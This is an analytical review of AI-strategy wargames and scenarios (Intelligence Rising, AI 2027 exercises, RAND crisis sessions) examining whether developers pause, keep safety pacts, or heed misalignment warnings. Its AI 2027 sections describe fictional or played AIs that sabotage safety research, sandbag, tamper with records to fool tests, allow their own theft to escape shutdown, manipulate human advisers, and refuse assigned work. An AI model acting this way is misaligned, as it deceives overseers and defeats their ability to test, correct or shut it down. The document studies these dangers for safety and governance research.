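This report is compatible with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because pausing earlier in the game is a different decision. At that point, nobody has a finished RTAI system to give up, and several turns may remain. When the facilitator offers a team the chance to delay, the team already has the system and may be one decision away from winning. A game could therefore include an earlier pause but no delayed deployment. A group might pause for a turn, complete its safety research and later deploy without any imminent concern, or it might pause and never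 reach RTAI, in which case no team would face the final choice.

Early pauses were probably uncommon, though the study includes no count. By its account, only a few games included an agreement to slow down or develop RTAI jointly, and somebody usually broke it. A team could also have paused alone, but that would have let its rivals in the race continue. The claim that pauses often prevented catastrophe therefore seems to describe only the games in which players paused, which may have been a small share of the 43.

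It is also uncertain how much the pauses improved the endings. Groups willing to pause may have trusted each other more from the start, and that trust could have helped them avoid sabotage and war. The facilitator's judgement also affected how much the extra safety work accomplished. The evidence that teams refused to delay is stronger because it depends less on how the facilitator thought the world would respond.

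Even so, the contrast gives companies writing conditional commitments a reason to try triggers based on early warning signs first, though the games cannot show that such triggers would work. Some players accepted a pause while the most dangerous system was still a stage away, but none accepted a delay once they had it. An early trigger would require a company to act while it still had relatively little to lose by stopping, whereas one based on the finished system would take effect when the temptation to ignore it was greatest.

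### The facilitators' influence on the results

The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They acknowledge that this led them to push stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They also note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that facilitators recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. They received a fixed fee for some games, but roughly half were unpaid.

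Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong. A facilitator with that goal might unintentionally influence a team's answer by describing a rival's progress in alarming terms just before offering the team the chance to delay. The study does not give the wording of the offer, so readers cannot judge how neutral it was.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, partly so that players would experience how quickly AI might advance. They later found that the faster timetable was surprisingly close to real progress. It still gave players less time to notice a problem, negotiate and complete safety research than the designers had originally expected real developers to have.

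These influences affect some findings more than others. The facilitators report that military conflict never improved how a game ended, but they helped decide what a conflict would do to data centres, researchers and global stability, so that result partly reflects their own beliefs. They had less control over whether a team accepted an explicit offer to delay. Because they want AI developers to be careful, though, they would also have had good reason to remember and report a team that accepted.

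Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run similar games so that researchers can compare the results. They mention a separate study, still unpublished when their paper appeared in 2025, that uses surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence on players more rigorously. Their account of what players learned is based on facilitators' impressions during and just after the games. A study of players' beliefs would help test that account, but it would explain the decisions to deploy only if players were asked why they made them.

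### A choice without a written promise

The published rules do not give companies a written safety framework. The early semi-structured version provided sheets with key information about each organisation and character, but Avin and colleagues mention no rule that required a company to stop under stated conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe none in the later version. A developer player who chose under pressure to deploy a risky system was therefore not necessarily breaking an earlier promise.

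The dates help explain this. The games began in September 2020, three years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, so players in those years had no such framework on which to model their decisions.

A written promise to stop under specific conditions might have changed some of those decisions. If a company had announced it before anyone knew who would lead the race, breaking it could have reduced the company's soft power, and a cautious player on the team could have cited it in arguments. The promise might also have made no difference once victory was close, and the 43 games cannot show which is more likely.

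The closest thing to a broken conditional commitment is one of the study's examples of deception. In it, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to do research that advances the capabilities frontier until all safety research is complete, then continues that research in secret. Unlike a frontier safety framework, which is a company's own standing policy, the treaty is an agreement with other parties made during play. The study does not count how many companies made or broke such promises.

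The example shows a weakness that treaties and company frameworks share. If only the company knows what its researchers are doing or what its tests have found, outsiders may not notice that it has failed to stop. A game could test this by giving a company's players a private test result that requires a pause and letting them decide whether to reveal it.

A newer version of the game may come closer to testing company commitments. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research about how to govern frontier AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study. They describe the tree too briefly to show whether it includes company safety frameworks or only government policies. They knew of such frameworks, since they cite those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and complain that the companies had made little visible progress in coordinating them. If the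 policy tree lets a company adopt a stopping rule early and face its trigger several turns later, records from those games could show whether players follow the rule when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

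## How developer players respond to signs of misalignment in the AI 2027 exercises

The AI in the AI 2027 exercise has its values from the start, so developer players may find signs of misalignment while they can still act. Players who carry on have either found nothing in their tests or ignored a warning. Players' accounts include a clear case of tests finding nothing and one of a pause, but no clear case of a company concluding that its model was misaligned and continuing anyway.

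### Nine months in a few rounds

The AI Futures Project says the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, although a past player commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* remembered it taking more than six. In Adler's session, the American president and the president's chief of staff were separate roles, and one person represented the whole AI safety community.

One session began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. At two or three months a round, a developer player would have three to five rounds to notice a problem, persuade colleagues and act on it.

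The project starts the exercise in April 2027 because it considers that the last point at which its forecast is close to robust. It thinks that before then governments are unlikely to intervene strongly and companies are unlikely to have security good enough to stop Chinese spies. The late start also skips the period when a company could calmly write a rule for when to stop. In Intelligence Rising, the pauses that helped came before anyone had the most dangerous system.

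Adler's AI, which put its own survival above humanity's good, could behave well in almost every test because few tests would force it to choose between the two. A decision to shut it down would force that choice, so the company's safety measure could trigger the behaviour that its tests had missed.

### The vote that divides AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's written scenario includes a detailed example of an ambiguous warning. OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI developer, has a model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human and secretly works against its developers. An older model discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during tasks that give it no reason to.

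Each sign of misalignment could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back its predecessor and build a more transparent model. The company's leaders are interested, but they keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo, and the American government sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. Here the story splits into two endings:

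- **Race.** The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the problem, and AI eventually replaces humanity.
- **Slowdown.** The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and researchers question isolated copies until their stories conflict. The company then shuts the model down.

The endings of AI 2027 diverge because two votes change. OpenBrain loses its lead when it slows down, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and its safer replacement speeds it up only 20-fold. The company recovers because the president makes its American competitors sell it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A real company promising to stop could not count on similar government help.

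The votes come from the AI 2027 team, so they don't measure how often players would choose each course. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI scheming in this way.

A reader also objected that in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it could notice the investigation and prepare. It might hide a backdoor in the network, let a competitor steal a copy of itself, or leak damaging information about cautious committee members. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far and replied that none of it had happened in the exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. If so, the exercises may have made containing a model after catching it look easier than it is.

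In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another written scenario, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it before anyone shuts it down. It also tampers with its records, so the safety tests give ambiguous results. The president eventually orders the shutdown because the model is more likely than not to be misaligned, but a copy is already outside the company's control. A rule that requires strong evidence before a shutdown could therefore take effect too late to contain the model, even if everyone obeys it.

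### An American pause and a cautious China

One player described two sessions with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American executive branch was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the other session, the worried and competent government was China, which considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Players in the remaining human roles, including the AI companies, acted roughly as the group expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

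The player attributed much of the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China's counterproposal in the American-pause session did not win support even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. In the cautious-China session, China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, although the late start gave it little time.

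In the cautious-China session, American companies tested their AI but did not detect its misalignment. The AI sought power while respecting some ethical limits. The tests mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so it could pass without hiding anything. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test environments are hard to build.

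A promise to pause if tests revealed misalignment would therefore never have taken effect. The Chinese government's fears were a different kind of warning, but a company could easily have dismissed them as a rival's attempt to slow it down.

Everyone important also had AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between humans. The player concluded that people under an AI's influence might even rewrite its "spec", the document that sets out how it should behave, to match the AI's own values. Leaders who took advice from the model they were judging could likewise change their company's stopping rule to suit it. The player was unsure whether real AIs would be this persuasive.

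During a power struggle inside one American company, the players used OpenAI's published spec as a reference for whose orders the AI would follow. To the extent that the AI was inclined to follow the spec, it would put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the model, second. It therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. A promise by "the company" to stop is hard to apply when two groups within it claim to be in charge.

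These sessions provide limited evidence about developers' choices. The American-pause session began with a government that already wanted to stop, so it tested what a pause might achieve more than whether a company would choose one. In the cautious-China session, the companies' lack of concern partly reflected how the players expected real companies to behave. The AI's values may also have differed between the sessions, so the change of government may not fully explain the difference in outcome.

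### When the AI refused to work

In another session, the Trump administration had taken over the leading American company. The company's AI refused to do any more capability research until people it trusted were in charge, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

Another participant, apparently describing the same session, said the AI was following its spec but did not trust the leadership to do the same. The participant thought the session was unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values: loyalty to the spec and a tendency to take short-sighted shortcuts to score well on tasks.

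In a different session, misaligned AIs refused to build much more intelligent successors because they doubted that they could control them. Capability work slowed in both sessions without any company choosing to keep a safety promise. Anyone counting slowdowns as evidence of developer restraint would have to exclude both sessions.

In another session, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know that. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, the AI's player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, its player explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with very advanced AI.

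A company could reasonably pause in that situation, because an AI that decides for itself when to use its abilities is not fully under the company's control, even if it means well. But false alarms can make the next warning easier to dismiss. In the written AI 2027 scenario, companies ignored their early AI lie detectors because the detectors raised so many false alarms.

### Telling missed warnings from ignored ones

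The accounts and the written endings can be compared by what the company knew when it continued or slowed down:

| Case | What the company knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious-China session | Its tests had missed the misalignment | Development continued and the AIs won |
| American-pause session | Unclear, but the government already wanted a pause | AI development paused and the humans won |
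| Sandbagging session | The AI openly underperformed, and players assumed it was misaligned | Players repeatedly tried to draw out its abilities |
| AI 2027 race ending | Several suspicious but inconclusive signs | The committee voted to continue |
| AI 2027 slowdown ending | The same signs | The committee voted to slow down |

Of the sessions that players describe, the one with the sandbagging AI comes closest to players ignoring a warning, though they may have been trying to measure the AI's abilities as a precaution. The clearest example of leaders seeing a warning and carrying on comes from the race ending of the written AI 2027 scenario, not from an exercise.

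A tally of endings would not be enough to show how developers respond to signs of misalignment, because it would also depend on whether their tests detected the problem. Suppose a company has a misaligned model. Let d be the probability that its tests reveal the problem, and r the probability that its leaders stop once they know. If the company stops only when its tests reveal the problem, it stops with probability d × r.

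If companies stopped in two out of ten such games, the tests might have caught the problem in all ten, with leaders acting on it in only two. Or the tests might have caught it in only two, with leaders acting both times. The companies would need a more binding rule in the first case and better tests in the second.

A clean test can also provide less reassurance than a company assumes. Suppose its leaders begin with a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. Their tests catch 30% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 10% of aligned ones. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is:

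(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

The company would still face almost the same risk as before the test. It could continue if it had promised to stop only when tests showed danger, but not if it had promised to stop unless tests gave good evidence of safety. The second promise is much more demanding, but it covers failures like the one in the cautious-China session.

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect more missed warnings as AI improves. A very intelligent AI that understands its situation might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Developers would then lack the quick, reliable feedback that engineers use to find and fix faults.

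### No published tally

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published a count of how often the leading company slowed down. It reports that most runs end with superintelligence, and that the AI follows human intentions in some runs but not others. Governments sometimes cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

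This summary cannot show how developers responded to warnings, because it would group a company that paused for three months and then built superintelligence with one that never paused. A more useful record would list, for each run, the AI's values, the signs that developer players saw and what they did next. The organisers could compile it with little effort, since the AI's values are set at the start and the facilitator sees most of the rest.

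Other groups also run the exercise, so the project's own records might be incomplete. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes how organisers ran the AI 2027 exercise once without changes, then adapted it into a three-hour, four-round game about AI and animal welfare.

### The 2026 proposal for delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The proposal, called Plan A, centres on an agreement in which the United States and China would both slow down and verify that the other is doing so. Companies would publish their AI research, and several companies and countries would reach similar levels of capability. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the other's newer data centres, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race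 faster.

The exercises helped inform AI 2027, but their influence on Plan A is less clear. The announcement does not mention them. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, calls for more written scenarios but does not mention tabletop exercises. At least one important part of the plan seems to have come from writing. While drafting an agreement to pause, the team realised that the agreement would need verification technology that did not yet exist, so they went back and added an urgent programme to develop it earlier in the story.

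The American-pause session resembled Plan A, but the humans' easy win there is weak support for the proposal. Its authors are much less optimistic. They give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay by Friedman, cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

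Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. The objection also applies to the American-pause session, because its rules supplied a government willing and able to lead. Kokotajlo accepts that persuading real governments will be hard, but in Axios' *First look* he defends recommending a good policy even to an audience that will probably not listen.

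### Who reports, and how fast the clock runs

The player who described the two contrasting sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they learned at a meeting but not who was there or who said what. The account therefore omits the player's own role and the other players' names, so readers cannot tell whether the person who played the AI company's leader worked at such a company, studied AI safety or had little experience of either.

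Players choose which sessions to describe. Public accounts give some detail on about six of the more than 30 sessions the project has run, and some of those six were special variants. An AI that goes on strike makes a better story than a company whose leaders see an ambiguous test result, worry briefly and carry on, so ignored warnings could be common in the exercises but missing from the accounts. Facilitators' quick rulings add more uncertainty. One past player, who remembered a session of more than six hours, wanted to trust that the game responded accurately to creative strategies but felt limited by the time available for each ruling.

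The exercise also assumes very fast progress. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its team considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but its median forecast was later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The project argues that the exact year matters less than how quickly AI improves once it can automate research, so similar events could happen in 2030 or 2035.

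The assumed speed of AI progress strongly affects how much ground a leading developer loses by pausing. If AI makes research 70 times faster, a rival that is two months behind can gain a huge advantage while the leader stops to investigate. With slower progress, the leader would lose much less ground during the same pause. Developer players in these exercises therefore have an unusually strong reason not to pause, and a player who refuses to pause might agree to it if AI were improving more slowly.

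## Safety pacts between rival developers and how they broke down

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but nobody loses ground if they all agree to slow down and keep the agreement. Only a few of the 43 Intelligence Rising games produced a pact to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI (RTAI) jointly. In those games, players often broke the pact while others kept it.

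### From shared research to late treaties

Players usually start with cooperation that requires little sacrifice. Companies coordinate some safety projects, or promise to publish safety results while keeping their capability research private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that by the middle of a game, players tend to create joint organisations. Some, such as an American industry body, work on safety. Others are partnerships between a government and its companies to build more capable AI, which can end a race between two American companies while speeding up the race with China.

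Treaty talks between the United States and China often start near the end of the game, when RTAI is close and both governments are alarmed. These talks are more common when players portray the two countries' leaders realistically, but with only minutes left, the players usually can't agree on terms. When they do sign a hurried treaty, someone often defects, and the game ends in cyberattacks or military force.

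The facilitators concluded that cooperation usually required a government to nationalise its companies or draw them into a partnership. This conclusion partly reflects their own rulings. They treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China, but made an American government that tried it pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress and a legal challenge from the company. A nationalised company also no longer decides whether to keep a promise, so these cases are better evidence of what governments could impose than of what rival companies would agree to.

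### The defection check

Facilitators had an optional procedure for finding out whether a treaty held:

1. The parties agree on an AI treaty. The United States and China lead it, and the companies support it.
2. The facilitator considers how much effort the players put into verification, meaning ways to check that everyone is complying. More effort makes defection harder.
3. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be.
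4. The facilitator works out what follows from the answers.

Usually at least one party to a treaty defected, and it was a team with significant resources for AI research. Most parties could still have kept their word in most of these games. For example, if each of four parties independently had a 20% chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Even so, the treaties would have failed at their main purpose, because teams with many researchers are the ones that most need to comply.

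Asking players whether they will keep a pact may encourage them to break it. The question reminds them that cheating is possible, and some may take it as a hint that the facilitator wants a twist. Players who know the procedure also know that their rivals are hearing the same question, which gives them a reason to expect a breach. Cheating is also easier for a player, who only has to give a one-word answer, than for a real company, which would have to hide staff, computing power and spending for months.

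Facilitators also have good reason to ask players whether they want to cheat. Real parties to a treaty can cheat at any time, and busy players might otherwise forget that they can. Players also don't accept every suggestion. They accepted the suggestion to cheat because it helped them win, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept the facilitator's offer to delay deployment, which would not have helped them win. The wording of the question probably affects how often players defect, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Designers could measure its effect by asking the question in half of the games and leaving players in the other half to cheat through ordinary secret actions.

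### How the Singapore Agreement collapsed

Players also break pacts without being prompted. The players and facilitator of one online session later published their recollections of the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where players negotiated it. The American team first proposed a pledge to publish all safety research. By the second or third turn, this had grown into a deal to stop most capability research, with the United States policing Alphabet and China policing Tencent.

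The agreement had several weaknesses:

- **Companies outside it kept going.** The facilitator ruled that companies without players, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue to advance. Alphabet and Tencent spent soft power urging them to stop, but some carried on.
- **Nobody had the job of enforcing it.** The early version had no arbiter, and governments had no assurance that they could inspect each other's work.
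- **A promise went missing.** One draft committed China to give up some cyber power and sign a no-hacking agreement. China's player left that line out of a revised draft, and the American player signed it under time pressure without noticing.

China then came close to winning through its lead in cyber power, a route that the research pact had left open. To prevent a Chinese victory, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and began work on AGI. Its player reasoned that other companies were getting close and that Alphabet should finish first because it had done the most safety research.

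Alphabet's player had wanted to keep the project secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw the breach. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States answered with nuclear weapons. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, and its attempt at AGI failed. China's coalition won through cyber power and later deployed a safe RTAI system.

Each player thought their own steps were defensible. The American team wanted to stop China from winning, Alphabet wanted the most careful developer to finish first, and China could present its attack as enforcement of the treaty. One American player later regretted not acting on the thought that another team's victory was better than everyone losing, and wished the game had a victory that all the teams could share.

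### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

That regret raises the question of how much a player values a rival's safe victory, a number the rules do not set. Two standard games from game theory show why it matters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to real AI companies. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare otherwise.

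A pact between companies A and B can be either game. Suppose that only the first company to finish deploys its system. If both keep the pact, each is equally likely to finish first, and the system has a 0.9 chance of being safe. If either breaks it, haste lowers the chance of safety to 0.6, no matter which company finishes first. If only one company breaks the pact, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing first. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the game.

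A player who cares only about winning values its own safe system at 1 and everything else at 0. The expected payoffs then form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A 0.45, B 0.45 | A 0.06, B 0.54 |
| **A breaks the pact** | A 0.54, B 0.06 | A 0.30, B 0.30 |

If players instead value a rival's safe system at 0.5, the same odds produce a stag hunt:

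| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A 0.68, B 0.68 | A 0.33, B 0.57 |
| **A breaks the pact** | A 0.57, B 0.33 | A 0.45, B 0.45 |

With these odds, the change happens when players value a rival's safe system at about 0.23. Under the winning conditions in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a rival's safe system earns a team nothing, so a player who takes the conditions literally values it at less than that and is in a prisoner's dilemma. All the teams can still gain from a pact, because an unsafe system makes every team lose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss, but that describes only the competition to win.

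### How verification changes the best reply

In the stag hunt, A should keep the pact if it thinks B has more than about a 53% chance of keeping it. A trustworthy inspector who merely reports that B is complying could therefore persuade A to comply too.

The same report would not help in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would comply, A would get 0.54 by breaking the pact and 0.45 by keeping it. Verification has to catch A early enough for B to respond. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret breach in time, and that both companies then race on equal terms, which is worth 0.30 to each. A's expected payoff from cheating becomes:

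0.54 × (1 − d) + 0.30 × d = 0.54 − 0.24d

This falls below 0.45 once d exceeds 0.375. A modest chance of early detection can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where keeping the pact is the best reply to a rival who keeps it. Players still need trust, because a player who expects the rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

The defection check represents some of this, since cheating is harder when players have worked on verification. But the parties answer separately and in secret, so none can wait for an inspector's report on the others before choosing. A version with several rounds of inspection would let players build confidence, and would show whether they respond to good news about a rival as well as bad news.

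### RAND's conditions for cooperation

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would cooperate. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives a value A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

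If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the outcome depends on how this compares with the shared cost:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, they face a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. Both going slowly is stable, but so is both accelerating.

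For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Two countries will race if they both estimate the shared cost at 1, but they could keep a pact if they both estimate it at 3 and trust each other.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. With probability p it does not arrive in a given round, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both go slowly and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. The countries cooperate until one defects, after which both accelerate permanently. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Rearranged, the condition for cooperation is:

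c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by defecting, including the better interim returns from cooperation, and the right side is what it gains from one round of cheating. If we use the numbers above with c = 1 and set C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5, cooperation holds only if p is above 0.5, which means AGI must have less than an even chance of arriving each round. As AGI gets closer, countries have less future cooperation to lose and could win the first-mover prize sooner.

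This is one reason late treaties may be fragile even among players who would have kept the same promise earlier. Countries also can't punish cheating they don't know about, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification even more important when decisions repeat.

The model treats countries as the players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the United States and China as the two main players. The model also assumes that governments control how fast their companies move. That assumption failed in the Singapore Agreement, which broke down because Alphabet went further than its government had allowed. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one thinks c is 3 and the other thinks it is 1, the worried country would keep a pact that the other is tempted to break.

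*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models another way waiting can weaken a pact. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats in secret can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. Cooperation remains possible while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pact. In Gan's example, cooperation remains possible until month 18.9. If the countries do matching safety research and verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. A treaty in Intelligence Rising may have to last several turns of a year or more each, so on these numbers players would need to keep strengthening their inspections.

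### When cooperation held

Avin and colleagues found that everyone often needed to cooperate on safety to reach a good outcome, and that some alliances were stable. They describe three circumstances that made agreements easier to establish, and each changes the payoffs in a different way.

Players inclined to cooperate put more value on a rival building a safe system, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Their behavior may be a poor guide to that of companies whose leaders badly want to win.

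Cooperation was more likely to last when players began it early, then maintained and expanded it. Early in a game, RTAI is unlikely to arrive in the next turn, so players who break a pact have more future cooperation to lose. But starting early is not enough. The Singapore Agreement began in the first few turns and still collapsed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw governments take strong action on safety early in some games, then turn to other goals.

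A shared threat could sometimes lead players to forgive espionage or poaching, either when a dangerous technology was nearly finished or after a major accident. In the prisoner's dilemma table, if players thought a rushed system had less than a 0.5 chance of being safe, even those who cared only about winning did better by keeping the pact as long as their rival did. But if the threat becomes obvious only when RTAI is nearly ready, there is little time to build a verification system.

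Avin and colleagues based these observations on a few semi-structured games, so they are only suggestions about what helps. After many more sessions, the later facilitators similarly thought the best chance came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and signing treaties with rigorous verification that covered companies as well as governments. Even when everyone complied, the game typically still ended with a dice roll for safety, because keeping a pact gives researchers time but doesn't guarantee that they will solve the problem.

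Newer exercises add little evidence about pacts that companies negotiate themselves. The players in Paris kept racing, and in an AI 2027 exercise where a pause held, a government led it. A better test would give several developer teams an enforceable draft agreement before anyone knew who would be ahead, then let them vote each turn on whether to renew it as the gap between them grew.

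## Exercises that put governments and developers in the same crisis

A government can make a developer's promise to stop easier to keep by holding rival companies to a pact, or harder to keep by offering one of them money to continue. In Intelligence Rising, a developer player negotiates with the government players and can refuse their requests. In most of RAND's published exercises, the players are all government officials, and AI companies appear only in their briefings.

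### Washington, Beijing and their companies in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American companies in Intelligence Rising tend to align themselves with the US government, even though they often act without its knowledge. Chinese companies coordinate more closely with their state, which gives that side an advantage because the company and government can use all four of their policy actions each turn for one strategy. An American company with a secret project may use one of its two actions to undermine its own government's plans.

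The difference also affects how far rivals can trust a promise to pause. If a Chinese company promises to pause, its rivals mainly need to know whether Beijing agrees. If Washington promises that American companies will pause, rivals also need to know whether the companies will obey, and in the Singapore Agreement Alphabet did not.

Some American companies in the game agree to work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, in exchange for resources or favourable policy. The dice rules show why a company might accept. In an invented example, a company has four units of AI talent and needs one success to complete its next capability project, which gives it an 80% chance. The government asks it to put one unit on weapons and pays enough for it to recruit two more. The company would then have five units for its own project and an 87% chance of completing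 it, so the deal would speed up the race to RTAI even if the government wanted only weapons.

The published rules give companies no written policy on weapons, so players who accept such deals aren't breaking a company rule. They also don't face employees who might resign over the contract. Real developers can have firmer limits. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons.

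Governments often wait until late in a game to use the tightest forms of control, including nationalisation. A government that takes over a company at that point inherits all the safety work the company has postponed. If only one turn remains, the government's players face the same choice the company would have faced.

Governments might choose more carefully than companies, since players portrayed both governments that way. In this game, a takeover could therefore enforce a promise to stop instead of overriding it. But the game is designed so that companies cause trouble for governments, which encourages government players to see themselves as the responsible side. The Singapore game also showed that governments' caution about AI did not always extend to military force.

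### RAND's simulated crisis committee

RAND's Day After AGI exercises explore how officials might respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. Girven, one of the researchers behind them, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. In autumn 2025, Girven reported that the team had run 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page.

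In the usual format, players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people, who do no preparation. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

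An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players then discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the players reconsider their advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes. The analysts look for the judgements on which the players' advice depended, and for the capabilities and "playbooks", or prepared plans, that players wished they had. The notes are a more reliable record than facilitators' memories, on which much of the 43-game study of Intelligence Rising relied. Smith and colleagues can therefore report how many of their four sessions a topic came up in.

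Those four sessions had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was made up entirely of current and former government people, while the third had one among its 12 participants. Smith and colleagues recruited the outside analysts from universities and think tanks, and their breakdown of participants has no category for AI company staff. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how Washington's policy community thinks than of how developers think.

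### When a company says it has built AGI

The Two Moonshots scenario begins with an intelligence report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support. Its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

A frontier safety framework might treat such a threshold as a trigger for stronger safeguards or a pause. The company in the scenario responds by asking for help, but RAND's designers chose that response, so it isn't evidence of what a real developer would do. The players' response does show what kind of government a developer might face.

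*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. Players often wanted to use capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove the bottlenecks slowing AI companies down. They also saw opportunities to give developers access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would increase what a company gave up by keeping a promise to stop, though they wouldn't force it to break one.

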